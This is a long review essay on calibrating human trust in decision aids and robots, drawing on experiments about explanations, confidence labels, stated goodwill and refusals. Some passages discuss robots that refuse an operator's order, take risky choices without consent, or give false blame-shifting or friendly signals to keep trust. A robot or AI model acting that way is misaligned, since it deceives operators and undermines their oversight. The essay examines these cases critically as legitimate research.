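Both papers by Gegoff and colleagues recommend tracking operators' eyes or covering information until operators choose to reveal it. Covering the map would be especially useful in the storm example. An operator who never uncovers it can't have noticed the storm, however long she spends reading the aid's reasons, while one who uncovers it and still sends vehicle 1 has a different problem. Like the scrambled text that researchers gave to driving models, the irrelevant reasons would keep the amount of detail the same but remove its value as evidence.

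My best guess from the existing results would be a mixture that changes with the operator's situation.

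## Reporting confidence, reliability and limits

When a machine gives reasons for its advice, they help operators recognize good advice more than catch bad advice. An obvious remedy is for the machine to warn operators when it may be wrong, which it can do with at least four different messages.

Suppose the robot over the earthquake valley reports that sector 5 is empty. It could add its overall reliability: "Reports like this are right 75% of the time." The operator can expect about 25 of the next 100 reports to be wrong, but she can't tell which ones. It could state its confidence in this case: "60% confident that sector 5 is empty." This helps her decide which reports to check first, but not what to look for. It could describe uncertainty about the surroundings: "Smoke may be hiding part of the sector." This directs her to the smoke, but it doesn't give the chance that the report is wrong,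 since the smoke may be covering only bare rock. Or it could explain a known weakness: "The heat sensor can't detect people under thick rubble." If she can see where the rubble is, she can predict errors that the robot's confidence doesn't account for.

Overall reliability and confidence are easy to confuse because both are percentages. If a robot is right 75% of the time in every sector, a confidence figure adds no information. But a robot with the same overall reliability might always be right in half the sectors and right only half the time in the rest. A confidence figure would then be very useful, provided the robot could tell the two kinds of sector apart.

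### Three earlier experiments

In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students viewed slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. They trusted their decision aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when the trust was unwarranted.

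That last finding weakens Lyons's reading of this work as evidence of better calibration. Suppose students are told that the aid sometimes mistakes shadows for people. A student could then discount the aid's answers on slides with shadows. Or she could excuse its errors because they have an innocent cause, which would make her trust a poor aid as readily as a good one. The rise in unwarranted trust suggests that at least some students excused the aid's errors.

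Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) studied disclosed reliability with a simulated aid for telling friendly soldiers from enemies. The aid couldn't recognize a friend whose transponder had failed, so a soldier it labelled "unknown" could be a friend or an enemy. They told half of their 24 participants how reliable the aid was, and those participants adjusted their response bias to its reliability more appropriately than the others did. An operator can use an overall reliability figure to decide how readily to agree with an aid, but not to pick out its wrong answers. Agreeing more readily also means accepting more wrong answers. Gegoff and colleagues told people in advance how reliable their vehicle-management aid was, and those with the more reliable aid let more of its bad advice through.

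Reporting confidence looked more promising. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving flight simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence. The pilots with the display had fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the network's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the icing when that response wasn't working.

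Many of these pilots reported a strategy of rejecting all low-confidence advice, so they also rejected it when it was right.

### Confidence and reasons together

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested confidence and reasons together. Its 131 students used the vehicle-management aid with both a sparse display and a fuller one that showed the aid's calculations. They had up to 25 seconds per mission and were told afterwards whether they and the aid had been right.

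For 67 of the students, each recommendation also carried a label, "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". In every 100 missions, 50 recommendations were labeled "highly confident", and 45 of those were right. The other 50 were labeled "somewhat confident", and 30 of those were right. The researchers accurately told the students that the labels meant a 90% and a 60% chance of being right.

The researchers hoped the two kinds of information would reinforce each other. Low confidence would prompt a student to read the calculations closely, and the fuller display would give her more to examine.

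| Display | Confidence labels | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse | No | 85% | 72% | 1.79 | −0.23 |
| Sparse | Yes | 87% | 72% | 1.83 | −0.27 |
| Fuller | No | 91% | 73% | 2.18 | −0.40 |
| Fuller | Yes | 91% | 73% | 2.13 | −0.39 |

Giving reasons improved only how people handled good advice. The labels had no significant overall effect on any measure, including decision time, workload and trust. They did not make the fuller display more useful. They may have slightly raised the hit rate with the sparse display, but the evidence was borderline.

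The students took the confidence labels into account. They took about 12.0 seconds to reach a correct decision when the aid was labeled somewhat confident and 10.3 seconds when it was labeled highly confident. They also reported slightly more workload and agreed with the aid less on the low-confidence missions.

| Label | Good advice accepted | Bad advice rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
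| Somewhat confident | 87% | 74% | 1.87 | −0.23 |
| Highly confident | 91% | 64% | 1.80 | −0.53 |

Students rejected more advice, both good and bad, when it was labeled "somewhat confident." They also spent more time on it, but their sensitivity, or ability to tell good advice from bad, was about the same under either label.

### Why the gains and losses cancelled

The two labels appeared equally often. Students leaned more towards agreeing on half the missions and less on the other half, and their average was close to that of students who had no labels.

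Even so, leaning with the odds ought to produce some gain. Signal detection theory allows a rough estimate of how much. If all mistakes cost the same, the best cut-off is

c = ln(share of advice that is wrong ÷ share that is right) / d′

If a student has a sensitivity (d′) of 1.9 and her aid is right 75% of the time, her best cut-off (c) without confidence labels is −0.58, and she would make the right decision in 86.4% of missions. With labels, her best cut-offs are −0.21 for "somewhat confident" advice and −1.16 for "highly confident" advice, and she would be right in 88.0% of missions. Using the labels perfectly would therefore add fewer than two correct decisions per 100. Real students came close to the ideal cut-off when the advice was labelled "somewhat confident", but were too wary when it was labelled "highly confident".

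So the experiment is weak evidence that people misuse confidence information. It mostly shows that these labels were of little use to people who could check the advice themselves. In practice missions without the aid, the students had chosen correctly 82% to 84% of the time, whereas the aid was correct 75% of the time. The participants in Wang and Pynadath's simulated building searches couldn't look inside a building before entering it, which may be why confidence messages helped them much more.

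The students' results also suggest that their own judgment helped most in the low-confidence missions. With the sparse display, they made about 40 right decisions in the 50 low-confidence missions, compared with 30 if they had agreed every time. In the 50 high-confidence missions they made about 43, compared with 45 if they had agreed every time, because they rejected about five good recommendations and only three bad ones. If they had followed all the highly confident advice and checked only the rest, they would have been right slightly more often with half the checking. But they would have missed all five of the confident errors, and the small gain in accuracy would not justify that if one of those errors could kill someone.

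McGuirl and Sarter's network gave a different result partly because its low confidence meant something else. According to *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, the network was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. If there are two possible answers, an operator who rejects such low-confidence advice will be right three times out of four. Suppose that each aid has high confidence in half its cases:

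| Operator's rule | Right decisions, aid at 89% and 25% | Right decisions, aid at 90% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the aid | 57% | 75% |
| Follow it only when its confidence is high | 82% | 65% |

The pilots' crude strategy works well with the first decision aid but badly with the second. With the second, a student who rejected every recommendation marked "somewhat confident" would reject 30 good ones to avoid 20 bad ones.

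When an aid's low-confidence advice is usually wrong, labelling it as low-confidence in effect retracts it. The operator could get most of the benefit without a confidence display if the designer made the aid withhold that advice, or reverse it where there are only two options. McGuirl and Sarter's result is still good evidence that professional pilots can act on changing confidence, but a designer shouldn't expect the same gain from an aid whose low-confidence advice is right more than half the time.

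### Collision advice at sea

Pharmer and colleagues ran two experiments on a simplified ship-steering task in which an aid called Caskade recommended which way to turn. One experiment tested explaining the aid beforehand, and the other tested stating its confidence. Students had to avoid colliding with a ship approaching from the right. The rules they had learned called for turning right to pass behind it, but sometimes turning left was the better choice.

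In the first experiment, 72 students learned beforehand that Caskade considered how far apart the ships would pass, how much the turn would take the ship off course, and whether the turn followed the rule. They did not learn how it combined these factors. Caskade was right in 28 of its 32 turn recommendations. Students accepted 61% of its correct recommendations to turn left, compared with 48% in an earlier experiment in which the aid ignored the rule. This was presumably because they knew that Caskade had considered the rule before advising them to break it. They also accepted less of its wrong advice, 68% compared with 85%.

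Pharmer and colleagues conclude that the explanation helped, but their comparison is weak evidence. They did not randomly assign students to hear the explanation, and Caskade's method had changed along with the instructions. Their introduction also gives the earlier acceptance rate for left turns as 63%, not 48%. The two figures may cover different sets of trials, but if 63% is the right comparison, acceptance did not increase. The researchers are also inconsistent about whether the ships passed at a safer distance.

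The students in this experiment were also poor at telling right recommendations from wrong ones. They accepted 72% of the right ones and 68% of the wrong ones, a d′ of about 0.1. Each student saw just four wrong recommendations, so the figure is imprecise, but "better calibrated" still seems to overstate the result.

In the second experiment, which had a proper control group, all 56 students heard about the three considerations, and half also saw a confidence figure with each recommendation. Caskade was now right in 24 of 32 turn recommendations, and its accuracy and stated confidence fell as the problems became harder.

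| Problem | Recommendations | Right | Confidence displayed | Recommendations followed, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 9 | 100% | 75–80% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 11 | 73% | 70–74% | 73.4% |
| Hard | 12 | 59% | 65–69% | 64.3% |

The confidence figures had no significant effect on compliance, safety or trust. Students who saw them followed 76.2% of the right recommendations and 60.6% of the wrong ones, compared with 74.5% and 51.3% for students who didn't. The increase in following wrong recommendations is the larger difference, but it could easily be chance. In the researchers' Bayesian test, the data on overall compliance were about three times as likely if the figures had no effect as if they had one. For wrong recommendations, the ratio was only about two to one, so the experiment can't rule out some harm.

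These confidence figures were a poor test of what confidence information can do. Caskade's accuracy varied by about 41 percentage points between easy and hard problems, but its stated confidence varied by at most 15. A student who saw "78%" could not tell that advice with this figure was always right. Advice marked "67%" seemed only a little worse, but it was wrong two times in five. Lee and See would call this poor resolution, and here the signal itself caused it.

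The figures tracked problem difficulty, so they may also have given students little new information. Pharmer and colleagues had expected students to rely on Caskade more when a problem was hard, but the students relied on it less. The researchers suggest that students had learned from feedback that Caskade erred more often on hard problems.

### Warning operators about their own trust

A machine could also monitor how much the operator relies on it and tell her when her trust is inappropriate. *Calibrating reliance on automated advice* tested a message of this kind, a reminder to check the display. The reminder didn't make people more accurate or increase the benefit of a fuller display.

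Like the "somewhat confident" label, the message prompts operators to be more careful without indicating where the mistake might be. It is also less specific, because the label applies to the recommendation on the screen, whereas an operator who trusts the aid too much in general may get the message while looking at a good recommendation.

Trust may also be the wrong thing to correct, because a message could change how much an operator trusts an aid without changing most of her behavior. In Pharmer and colleagues' first experiment, differences in trust accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in how often students followed Caskade.

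### When a confidence signal should help

A confidence signal should help most when it sharply separates good advice from bad and the operator has no better way to tell them apart. The building searches met both conditions, but the vehicle task met neither very well. The operator also needs a useful way to respond to low confidence. A searcher can put on protective gear, which takes little time and protects her whether or not the robot is wrong. A student who doubts a vehicle recommendation can only pick the other vehicle or redo the calculation.

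Confidence signals may also help when operators are short of time. Bartlett and McCarley gave people an aid for judging whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. Stating the aid's certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage did not improve performance. Wiczorek and Manzey had better results with alarms that distinguished "potentially too high" from "too high" than with alarms that only sounded or stayed silent. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* points out that people in the alarm studies had a second task to do at the same time. An operator who can't check everything can use a confidence signal to choose what to check. This explanation still needs a direct test, in which the same people use the same signal with and without a second task.

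A confidence signal can't warn of a problem that the machine has no information about. An aid that has failed to detect a storm can't lower its confidence because of it, and may label its worst advice "highly confident". The students accepted more bad advice when it had that label. Explaining a known weakness to operators can help in some of these cases, because they can then recognize the conditions themselves.

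Designers could also make a low-confidence message such as "somewhat confident" more specific by naming something to check. The uncertainty statements that helped students reject wrong plans in Mercado and colleagues' study did this, for example by mentioning fog. The robot in the valley could give both its confidence level and the reason for its doubt: "60% confident that sector 5 is empty. Smoke is hiding the north side." The operator would know that this report needs a second look and could send another aircraft straight to the north side.

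## Stating purpose, goodwill and shared roles

Reasons and confidence figures help an operator judge whether a robot can do its job, but she may also need to know whose interests it is designed to put first. Suppose the robot over the earthquake valley detects a possible survivor beside a burning building. It could risk the aircraft by flying close enough to check whether the person is alive, or it could keep its distance and report an uncertain result. Its choice depends on how its designers weighed the loss of an aircraft against a person's life, which the operator can't infer from the quality of its sensors.

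### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, argued that people judge someone's trustworthiness by their ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means having the skills to get results in a particular area, so a manager may trust a gifted analyst with figures but not with an important customer. Benevolence means wanting to do good to the person who trusts you, apart from any personal gain. Integrity means keeping to principles that person finds acceptable.

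Mayer and colleagues give the example of a mentor. A junior employee may hesitate to admit a mistake to a brilliant and honest manager who has no particular attachment to her. A manager who is kind but doesn't know what to say to whom could damage her career by trying to help. They also separate trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes people who bring bad news is predictable, but that won't encourage anyone to bring him any.

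Their model is about people, and it assumes that the trusted party seems to act by choice. Lee and See pointed out that automation has no intentions, so a belief in its benevolence is a belief about its designer. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) repeat the point in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, but expect that people may come to believe that more autonomous machines have intentions. A robot has priorities whatever people believe about its intentions. If it uses a POMDP, its priorities are the rewards that its designers assigned to each outcome.

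Lyons's intentional model covers these priorities, and his teamwork model covers who is responsible for what. But a message about intentions can combine a prediction of what the machine will do with a claim about its motive. Lyons and colleagues give the example of a message that a machine plans to complete the tasks in area 3 because it knows they are important to its partner. The partner can check within minutes whether the machine does the tasks, but this doesn't confirm the motive, because the machine might do the same tasks without it.

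### A wingman that offered support

Lyons and colleagues observe that a pilot treats the autopilot as part of the aircraft's controls, even though his life depends on its decisions. They expect the same pilot to recoil if his commander replaced his trusted wingman with an autonomous drone on a dangerous mission. He would have to believe that the drone would protect him even if he didn't constantly watch it.

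Panganiban, Matthews and Long (2020) tested whether a machine could encourage that belief by announcing its intentions. As van de Merwe and colleagues describe it, participants worked with an automated wingman that was meant to counter enemy surface-to-air missiles. When the wingman communicated that it intended to support them and correct their errors, their workload fell. Participants only had to monitor the wingman, so the experiment couldn't show whether they would have relied on it when they shouldn't.

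The lower workload is a benefit only if the wingman provides the promised help. Suppose a pilot makes ten errors on a mission and catches eight of them by double-checking, which leaves two. Reassured by the wingman, she checks less and catches only five. If the wingman then corrects half of the other five, 2.5 errors are left on average, more than the two left without it. To decide how much less to check, she would need to know about the wingman's ability, specifically how many of her errors it can catch.

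### Security robots with stated intentions

In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), Lyons and colleagues studied stated intentions in a robot that could use force. The 320 participants watched a video of a robot guarding an entrance. The robot checked visitors' credentials, admitted those it could verify and sent anyone else back to a security checkpoint. It used a nonlethal device on one of the three visitors, an actor working with the researchers. The experiment combined two levels of reliability with four versions of the robot's stated social intent, with about 40 participants in each combination.

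A robot's reliability affected both how much people trusted it and how trustworthy they judged it to be. Its stated intent reportedly affected their judgments of trustworthiness. According to Lyons and colleagues' review, people rated a robot with a self-sacrificing intent higher on benevolence and integrity than robots with other stated intents.

The higher integrity rating is hard to justify. Mayer and colleagues say integrity depends on factors such as past conduct, reports from other people, and whether actions match words. Three encounters at a checkpoint gave participants little chance to see whether the robot would sacrifice itself for anyone, so they probably based their ratings on its statement.

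Lyons, Jessup and Vo followed this with *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (2022), in which 340 people recruited online judged a security robot. The researchers varied how much authority the robot had to make decisions and whether its intent was benevolent or self-protective. People trusted the benevolent robot more. Intent and authority also interacted, which suggested that intent may matter most when the robot can decide how to act on it.

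That interaction reflects well on the participants' judgment. A robot's priorities matter little to a visitor if a human guard has to approve every use of the device, but they matter a great deal if the robot decides alone. The participants seem to have treated the stated intent as information about what the robot might do to them, not just as something pleasant to hear.

The comparison can't show whether the benevolent statement raised trust or the self-protective one lowered it. The difference matters because the self-protective statement is more believable. Almost any manufacturer would like to call its robot benevolent, but few would falsely say that their robot puts itself first. A visitor who reads that it does has good reason to keep her distance.

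Both experiments measured opinions about a robot that participants never had to depend on. *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* suggests that telling people about a robot's intent-based programming might increase public acceptance of robots authorized to use force, though acceptance is not the same as well-calibrated trust.

### Team language and the division of work

A robot can also suggest goodwill by talking like a member of the team. In 2020, Guznov, Lyons and colleagues had people supervise a ground robot that sent them text messages. They varied how much information the messages contained and whether the robot used "we" statements to present itself and the person as a team. More information had both benefits and limitations. The team language was ineffective and potentially harmful, and the researchers advise caution with anything meant to make a team feel more united.

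"We" may fail because it doesn't assign work to anyone. If the robot in the valley reported, "We need to notify the emergency crews," the operator might reasonably wait for the robot to do it. "The operator must notify the emergency crews" is less friendly but makes clear who must do it. Guznov and colleagues' result doesn't establish that ambiguity was the cause, but a designer can satisfy Lyons's teamwork model without using "we."

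Lyons cites an experiment by Parasuraman and Miller in which people trusted an automated system more, and performed better with it, when its feedback was patient instead of impatient. Other evidence suggests that style has limited influence. In a simulated cordon-and-search task, 32 participants worked with a robot that used both directive and nondirective styles. Their performance depended more on how busy they were than on the robot's style. Style had some effect on response times and workload, but this may be because the two styles also gave participants different feedback.

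A robot's rank can also affect how much people trust it. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* found that people trusted lower-ranked teammates more than higher-ranked ones and human-like teammates more than machine-like ones. The researchers concluded that a human-like agent of lower rank is the best choice for trust and a sense of shared responsibility. Rank is useful information if the operator learns from it who has the final say. But rank doesn't affect whether a robot's heat sensor can find people under rubble, so an operator who believes a robot's report more readily because the robot is junior has poorly calibrated trust.

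### Messages about the operator's own state

Under Lyons's human state model, a robot should convey what it has inferred about the operator's fatigue, workload or emotions. People seem to want help based on such inferences. *Can Machine Learning be a Good Teammate?* describes a survey in which more than 1,100 users of smart technology rated the characteristics of teammates. By their ratings, a good machine teammate has common, helpful goals and steps in when someone is overloaded.

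Direct tests of such messages are scarce. Lyons and colleagues wrote in 2021 that little research existed on algorithms that let a robot recognize human shortcomings or errors and offer to help. The closest example is the automated wingman, which announced that it would correct a pilot's errors, but a message about errors differs from one about tiredness.

In a related experiment, Lakhmani (2019) varied what a robot teammate conveyed and how it communicated with its human partner. Responding to the robot reduced the number of correct identifications people made, but only when the robot conveyed nothing beyond its own decision process. This is a concern for any robot that asks "Are you overloaded?", because the question takes attention from someone who may have none to spare.

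The robot will also sometimes be wrong about whether an operator is overloaded. Suppose she is overloaded for 10% of her shift, and the robot detects 80% of the overloaded periods but mistakes 15% of the normal ones for overload. In 100 assessments, it would correctly report overload 8 times and falsely report it 13.5 times on average. More than six in ten of its overload messages would be false, even though it would judge most periods of both kinds correctly.

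A false message matters less if the robot asks before acting, because the operator can say no. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* explains why asking isn't always possible. A system that always waits for a lengthy confirmation is of little use to a pilot who is losing consciousness. But if it abruptly takes control because it has inferred overload, it may surprise the pilot, threaten her professional identity and make her less willing to rely on it later. The framework proposes deciding beforehand who has authority, through training and rules for particular scenarios. It also notes that pilots' trust will depend on whether they consider the system's access to their physiological data legitimate.

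An experiment could test the part of this proposal about messages. Three robots would make the same inferences about an operator's workload, including some deliberately wrong ones. One would change its level of autonomy silently, one would change it and give the reason, and one would ask first. Experimenters could count how often operators accepted the change when they were overloaded and refused or reversed it when they weren't. Operators have evidence about their own condition that the robot lacks, so they might catch these mistakes more easily than mistakes in a vehicle recommendation, though they might also be too tired to judge.

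### Goodwill as a cheap signal

The main objection to stated goodwill is that a designer can add it to a bad robot as easily as to a good one. Any trust gained from a message like the "best interests" one that Lyons and Havig proposed is therefore not based on evidence about the robot.

*Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this danger extends beyond questionnaires. Its experiment used a physical robot, and friendly behavior instead of statements. Eighty students each searched an outdoor area for cubes that would help them decipher a code. Each student searched with a robot dog that a hidden researcher controlled. The dog was either good at finding useful cubes or found only one. It was also either attentive or aloof. The attentive dog followed the student around, did a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube, and shook and lowered its head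 when she found a useless one.

The students then solved nine visual puzzles, and the dog recommended an answer to each by standing next to it. Manor and colleagues had warned the students that the dog was still learning and might make mistakes. It recommended wrong answers to five of the harder puzzles, and the researchers measured how often students copied those answers.

Among students whose dog had searched badly, those with the attentive dog copied more of its wrong answers than those with the aloof one, and about as many as students whose dog had searched well. The trust questionnaire showed the same pattern. In interviews, 68% of students with the attentive but incompetent dog described high trust in its judgment, compared with 30% of those with the aloof and incompetent one. One student said he trusted the dog because "it made me feel that I could count on it".

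The result for copied answers is statistically borderline, with only 20 students in each group. The attentive dog's friendly behavior was also somewhat informative. It danced for useful cubes and shook its head at useless ones, which showed that it could tell them apart even though it was bad at finding them. A student could reasonably have given it some credit for that, but this doesn't justify copying its answers to abstract puzzles, which require a different ability. The same criticism applies to the students who trusted the dog that was good at searching.

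Manor and colleagues suggest applying their finding to a warehouse robot arm, which could lean, gaze and gesture cheerfully to keep a worker's trust despite occasional errors. This might stop the worker from abandoning a useful machine after one mistake, but it might also keep her following a machine whose errors are becoming frequent. Their experiment gives more reason to worry about the second outcome, because it counted only wrong recommendations.

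Defenders of stated purpose can reply that a robot's statement is a prediction that people can check against what the robot later does. Mayer and colleagues expect people to judge each other this way. They propose that integrity matters most early in a relationship and that benevolence matters more as the two parties get to know each other.

The reply works only if the statement rules something out. A single flight could disprove the valley robot's rule about turning back at 20% battery, but "the robot acts in your best interests" is compatible with almost anything it does, since even a bad outcome may show only that the robot lacked ability. *Intent-Handover* (2025) reports that people rated a robot as less competent and less reliable when it handed them objects without regard to which part they would need to use, but their ratings of its benevolence didn't change. That was reasonable, since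 a clumsy handover is poor evidence of ill will, but it also means that people can keep believing in a robot's goodwill despite a good deal of bad performance.

Some promises also take a long time to check. Suppose a security robot's stated rule is to protect people before itself, and it breaks the rule in 10% of the cases where the two conflict. An observer would have to watch 22 conflicts to have a 90% chance of seeing at least one breach, because the chance of seeing none is 0.9²², or just under 10%. If a conflict arises in one shift out of 20, that would take about 440 shifts. Visitors at a checkpoint will never see that many conflicts, and most operators won't either.

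Testers could stage 22 conflicts much sooner, and an owner with many robots could pool their records. Either would give the operator evidence to go with the statement, such as "In 200 staged conflicts, this robot put people first in 198." The figure would need updating whenever the manufacturer changed the software.

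## Explaining unexpected behavior

An operator may know a robot's priorities and still not recognize them in its behavior. She can see when the robot over the earthquake valley leaves a fixed route, but if she gives it only a goal, such as finding the survivors in sector 5, she has to work out whether each turn serves that goal, and she often sees the turn before the reason for it. Kox and colleagues expect more of these surprises as people start telling robots what to do instead of how to do it.

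Suppose the robot turns away from sector 5 and flies up a side valley. It may have made an error, such as misreading its position. It may have a good reason to deviate, such as a newly detected heat source. Or it may be refusing the operator's order to return so that it can stay with a survivor. On her map, all three cases look like a robot in the wrong place. She should take over if it has made an error and leave it alone if the deviation is justified. If it is refusing an order, she has to decide whose priorities to follow, and she may have information that the robot lacks.

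In a household example from Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), a user asks a robot to move groceries to the kitchen counter. Someone else in the house has already told the robot to keep the counter clear, so it puts the groceries elsewhere, and the user can't tell why. A deviation can also be deliberate but mistaken. If a robot wrongly identifies a road as blocked, it will take a detour, and its explanation will sound just like one for a sensible detour.

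### Who gets the blame

People who see a robot do something odd may blame the robot, a colleague or themselves, and an explanation can change whom they blame. Kim and Hinds (2006) found in *Who Should I Blame?* that explanations can shift blame from other people to the robot, especially when the robot has more autonomy. Autonomy can also shift blame without any explanation. Furlough, Stokes and Gillan later studied errors by robots at NC State, and the university reported that participants usually blamed the robot when told that it was autonomous and that the human was only monitoring it.

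Blame affects what people try to fix. If a delivery robot takes medicine to the wrong ward because its map is out of date, a nurse who blames the porter will complain to the porter, and the map will stay wrong. A message about the map would help her report the right problem. But if the porter had typed in the wrong ward, a message attributing the error to the map would also shield him from blame, and he could make the same mistake again.

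In *Explanations and trust* (2023), Lyons, Hamdan and Vo studied both blame and trust by showing 148 participants online videos of a search-and-rescue robot. The robot followed its planned path in the first search but left it in the second. A debriefing between a person and the robot followed each search, and the researchers compared four ways of handling the explanation after the deviation. After the robot left its path, participants trusted it less, gave it lower ratings for ability, benevolence and integrity, and held it more responsible and the human less. Explanations of why the robot had left the path limited the loss of trust best when they referred to what it had noticed in its surroundings.

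That kind of explanation gives the operator a fact she didn't have, as Lyons's environment model would lead a designer to expect. A reason based on the surroundings is also easier to check than one based on the robot's intentions, at least for someone with a camera feed. The participants couldn't check, because they only watched recordings. The researchers varied the explanation but not the quality of the robot's decision, so the experiment can't show whether people would have kept their trust as readily after a bad decision.

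### A detour across a dry river

Kox and colleagues varied both the explanation and the outcome of the detour. In their 2024 experiment, 82 people, mostly students, walked through a virtual landscape with a four-legged robot. They had to reach a drop zone in time for a helicopter to deliver supplies, and on the way they counted red and blue barrels that might be bombs. They had seen the route in a video and walked it once in training, crossing a river by a bridge.

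In the main mission, the robot turned off this route at a point where participants couldn't see the river. It did so silently for half of them. The others had heard regular spoken updates throughout, and the robot now told them that it had detected a faster route because the river had dried up. At the riverbed, half the participants in each group read on the screen that the team had crossed and arrived two minutes early. The rest read that the river had not fully dried up, quicksand had blocked the way, and the mission had failed.

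Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 four times during this mission. The average was 5.1 before the turn, with no significant difference between the groups. Immediately after the turn, people who had heard the explanation rated the robot 1.2 points higher than those who hadn't. The gap shrank to 1.0 before the outcome and 0.8 after it, but remained significant. The outcome made a difference of 1.6 points. We can estimate each group's ratings from these differences if we assume that the effects of explanation and outcome add up.

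| Robot's behavior | Just after the turn | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained the detour | about 5.2 | about 5.7 | about 4.1 |
| Turned silently | about 4.0 | about 4.9 | about 3.3 |

The assumption is reasonable, because Kox and colleagues found no sign that the explanation changed the effect of the outcome. Failure reduced trust in the robot by about as much whether or not it had explained itself, although they had expected an explanation to lessen the loss. When a robot that had given no explanation succeeded, people regained much of the trust they had lost after the turn. After the outcome, trust did not differ significantly between people whose robot had succeeded without explaining itself and people whose robot had explained itself and failed.

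The explanation seems to have increased trust because the robot had done something that needed explaining, not just because the robot talked. The robot also talked during training, when it announced turns that everyone expected, and those updates made no difference to trust. The explanation did not raise participants' reported workload or make them worse at counting barrels.

Two features of the experiment limit what designers can learn from it. Participants had to stay close to the robot whatever they thought of it, so nobody could refuse the detour, and the experiment measured trust but not reliance. The groups were also small, with 20 or 21 people each. The group that would later read about the quicksand already rated the robot's benevolence lower before it turned, which can only have been chance.

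### When a robot refuses

A detour may benefit the operator, such as through an earlier arrival, but a refusal leaves her without help. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, had 38 people play a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Some fires required both the player and the robot. Halfway through the game, the robot declined to come for 30 seconds because it was helping someone leave the building, though the player couldn't see it doing so. Half the players read only "I'm busy," while the other half read that the robot first had to help someone evacuate.

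Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 at points during the game.

| Robot's message | Before the refusal | Just after it | End of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm busy" | 8.1 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| Reason given | 8.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |

The reason barely reduced the initial fall in trust, but players who had read it regained almost all their trust by the end. Webb and colleagues suggest that people first react emotionally to rejection and then judge it more calmly. This could also explain why Kox and colleagues found that an explanation prevented the fall, since people in their study were told about a faster route and had no rejection to get over.

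The evidence for better recovery comes from the single trust question. Players also answered a longer questionnaire before and after the game, and on that measure trust fell by 6.4 points in the "I'm busy" group and 5.8 points in the other. The two declines are nearly the same size, although Webb and colleagues stress that only the 6.4-point decline was statistically significant.

The robot also had a good reason to refuse in both groups, so players who read "I'm busy" ended up trusting it too little. If a software fault had left the robot circling an empty corridor, the same message about an evacuation would presumably have restored their trust too, even though it would have been false.

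When a robot doesn't explain its unexpected behavior, people come up with their own explanations. In *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024), Milivojevic, Sobhani and colleagues interviewed people who had searched an unfamiliar place with two physical robots, one of which had stopped responding when they called it. Their most common first reaction was to call the other robot instead. Some first suspected a malfunction and questioned the robot's integrity only after several failures. One participant said that after it started working again he would go back to "like half trust", because he knew it could cut out for a long time. His caution was sensible because the robot did cut out, and an explanation that restored his full trust would have made his judgment worse.

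Some refusals shouldn't be the robot's decision. Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, consider a robot that must choose between surveying a building and helping a civilian escape. They argue that it should ideally pass the choice to a human, and that the team should agree before the mission on when the robot may decide alone. Kox and colleagues likewise suggest that a robot ask permission before it departs from the plan, or that people define in advance when it may do so.

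### Errors, choices and convenient reasons

The content of an explanation affects which kind of trust it restores. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, had 44 students carry out two virtual scouting missions, each with a partner who guided them around explosives. In both missions an explosion went off a few meters ahead of them. After one, the partner said that its sensor had been too weak to detect the device. After the other, it said that it had knowingly taken the quicker, riskier route because they were losing time. The partner was a robot for half of the students and a human for the rest, which made no significant difference. These are the average ratings after the explosion, on a scale from 1 to 5:

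| Rating of the partner | Error: before and after explanation | Choice: before and after explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | 2.4, then 3.0 | 2.4, then 2.8 |
| Benevolence | 3.1, then 3.8 | 3.2, then 2.7 |
| Integrity | 3.0, then 3.8 | 3.1, then 3.2 |

The fall in benevolence after the choice makes sense because the students had learned that their partner would trade their safety for speed, and they could expect it to do so again. The explosion was equally dangerous in both missions, so this is some of the best evidence that people pay attention to the content of an explanation.

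The higher ability ratings after the partner blamed its sensor are harder to justify, because a sensor that was too weak to detect one explosive will probably be too weak to detect the next. Kox and colleagues offer two possible reasons for the rise. The partner admitted that it had failed to advise the student correctly, which may have worked as an apology. Some students also seem to have seen the partner as a competent robot that had received bad information from a separate sensor, although someone following a robot through a minefield depends on both.

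These results give manufacturers an incentive to have their robots give false explanations. People think worse of a robot's motives when it honestly reports that it took a calculated risk, but they forgive it when it describes the same event as a sensor fault. Webb and colleagues cite a similar result from Bai and Chen, whose robot departed from a person's directions in a navigation task. Trust recovered most when the robot blamed external factors and least when it admitted a failure of integrity. A company that chose its robot's explanations by their effect on trust would therefore end up with a robot that blamed external factors such as the weather, and the operator would wait for better weather when she should be changing the robot's priorities.

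### Explaining the rule beforehand

An operator can recognize an error more easily if she knows beforehand what the robot is supposed to do. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of Explanation on Trust of a Novel Mobile Robot*, tested this with a small physical robot that drove across three large maps. Sixty people watched it while playing the video game Snake, and pressed a button if the robot entered a certain kind of square, such as water. Half of them had also heard that it was designed to avoid those squares. Each person saw one run without an error, one with an early error and one with a late error.

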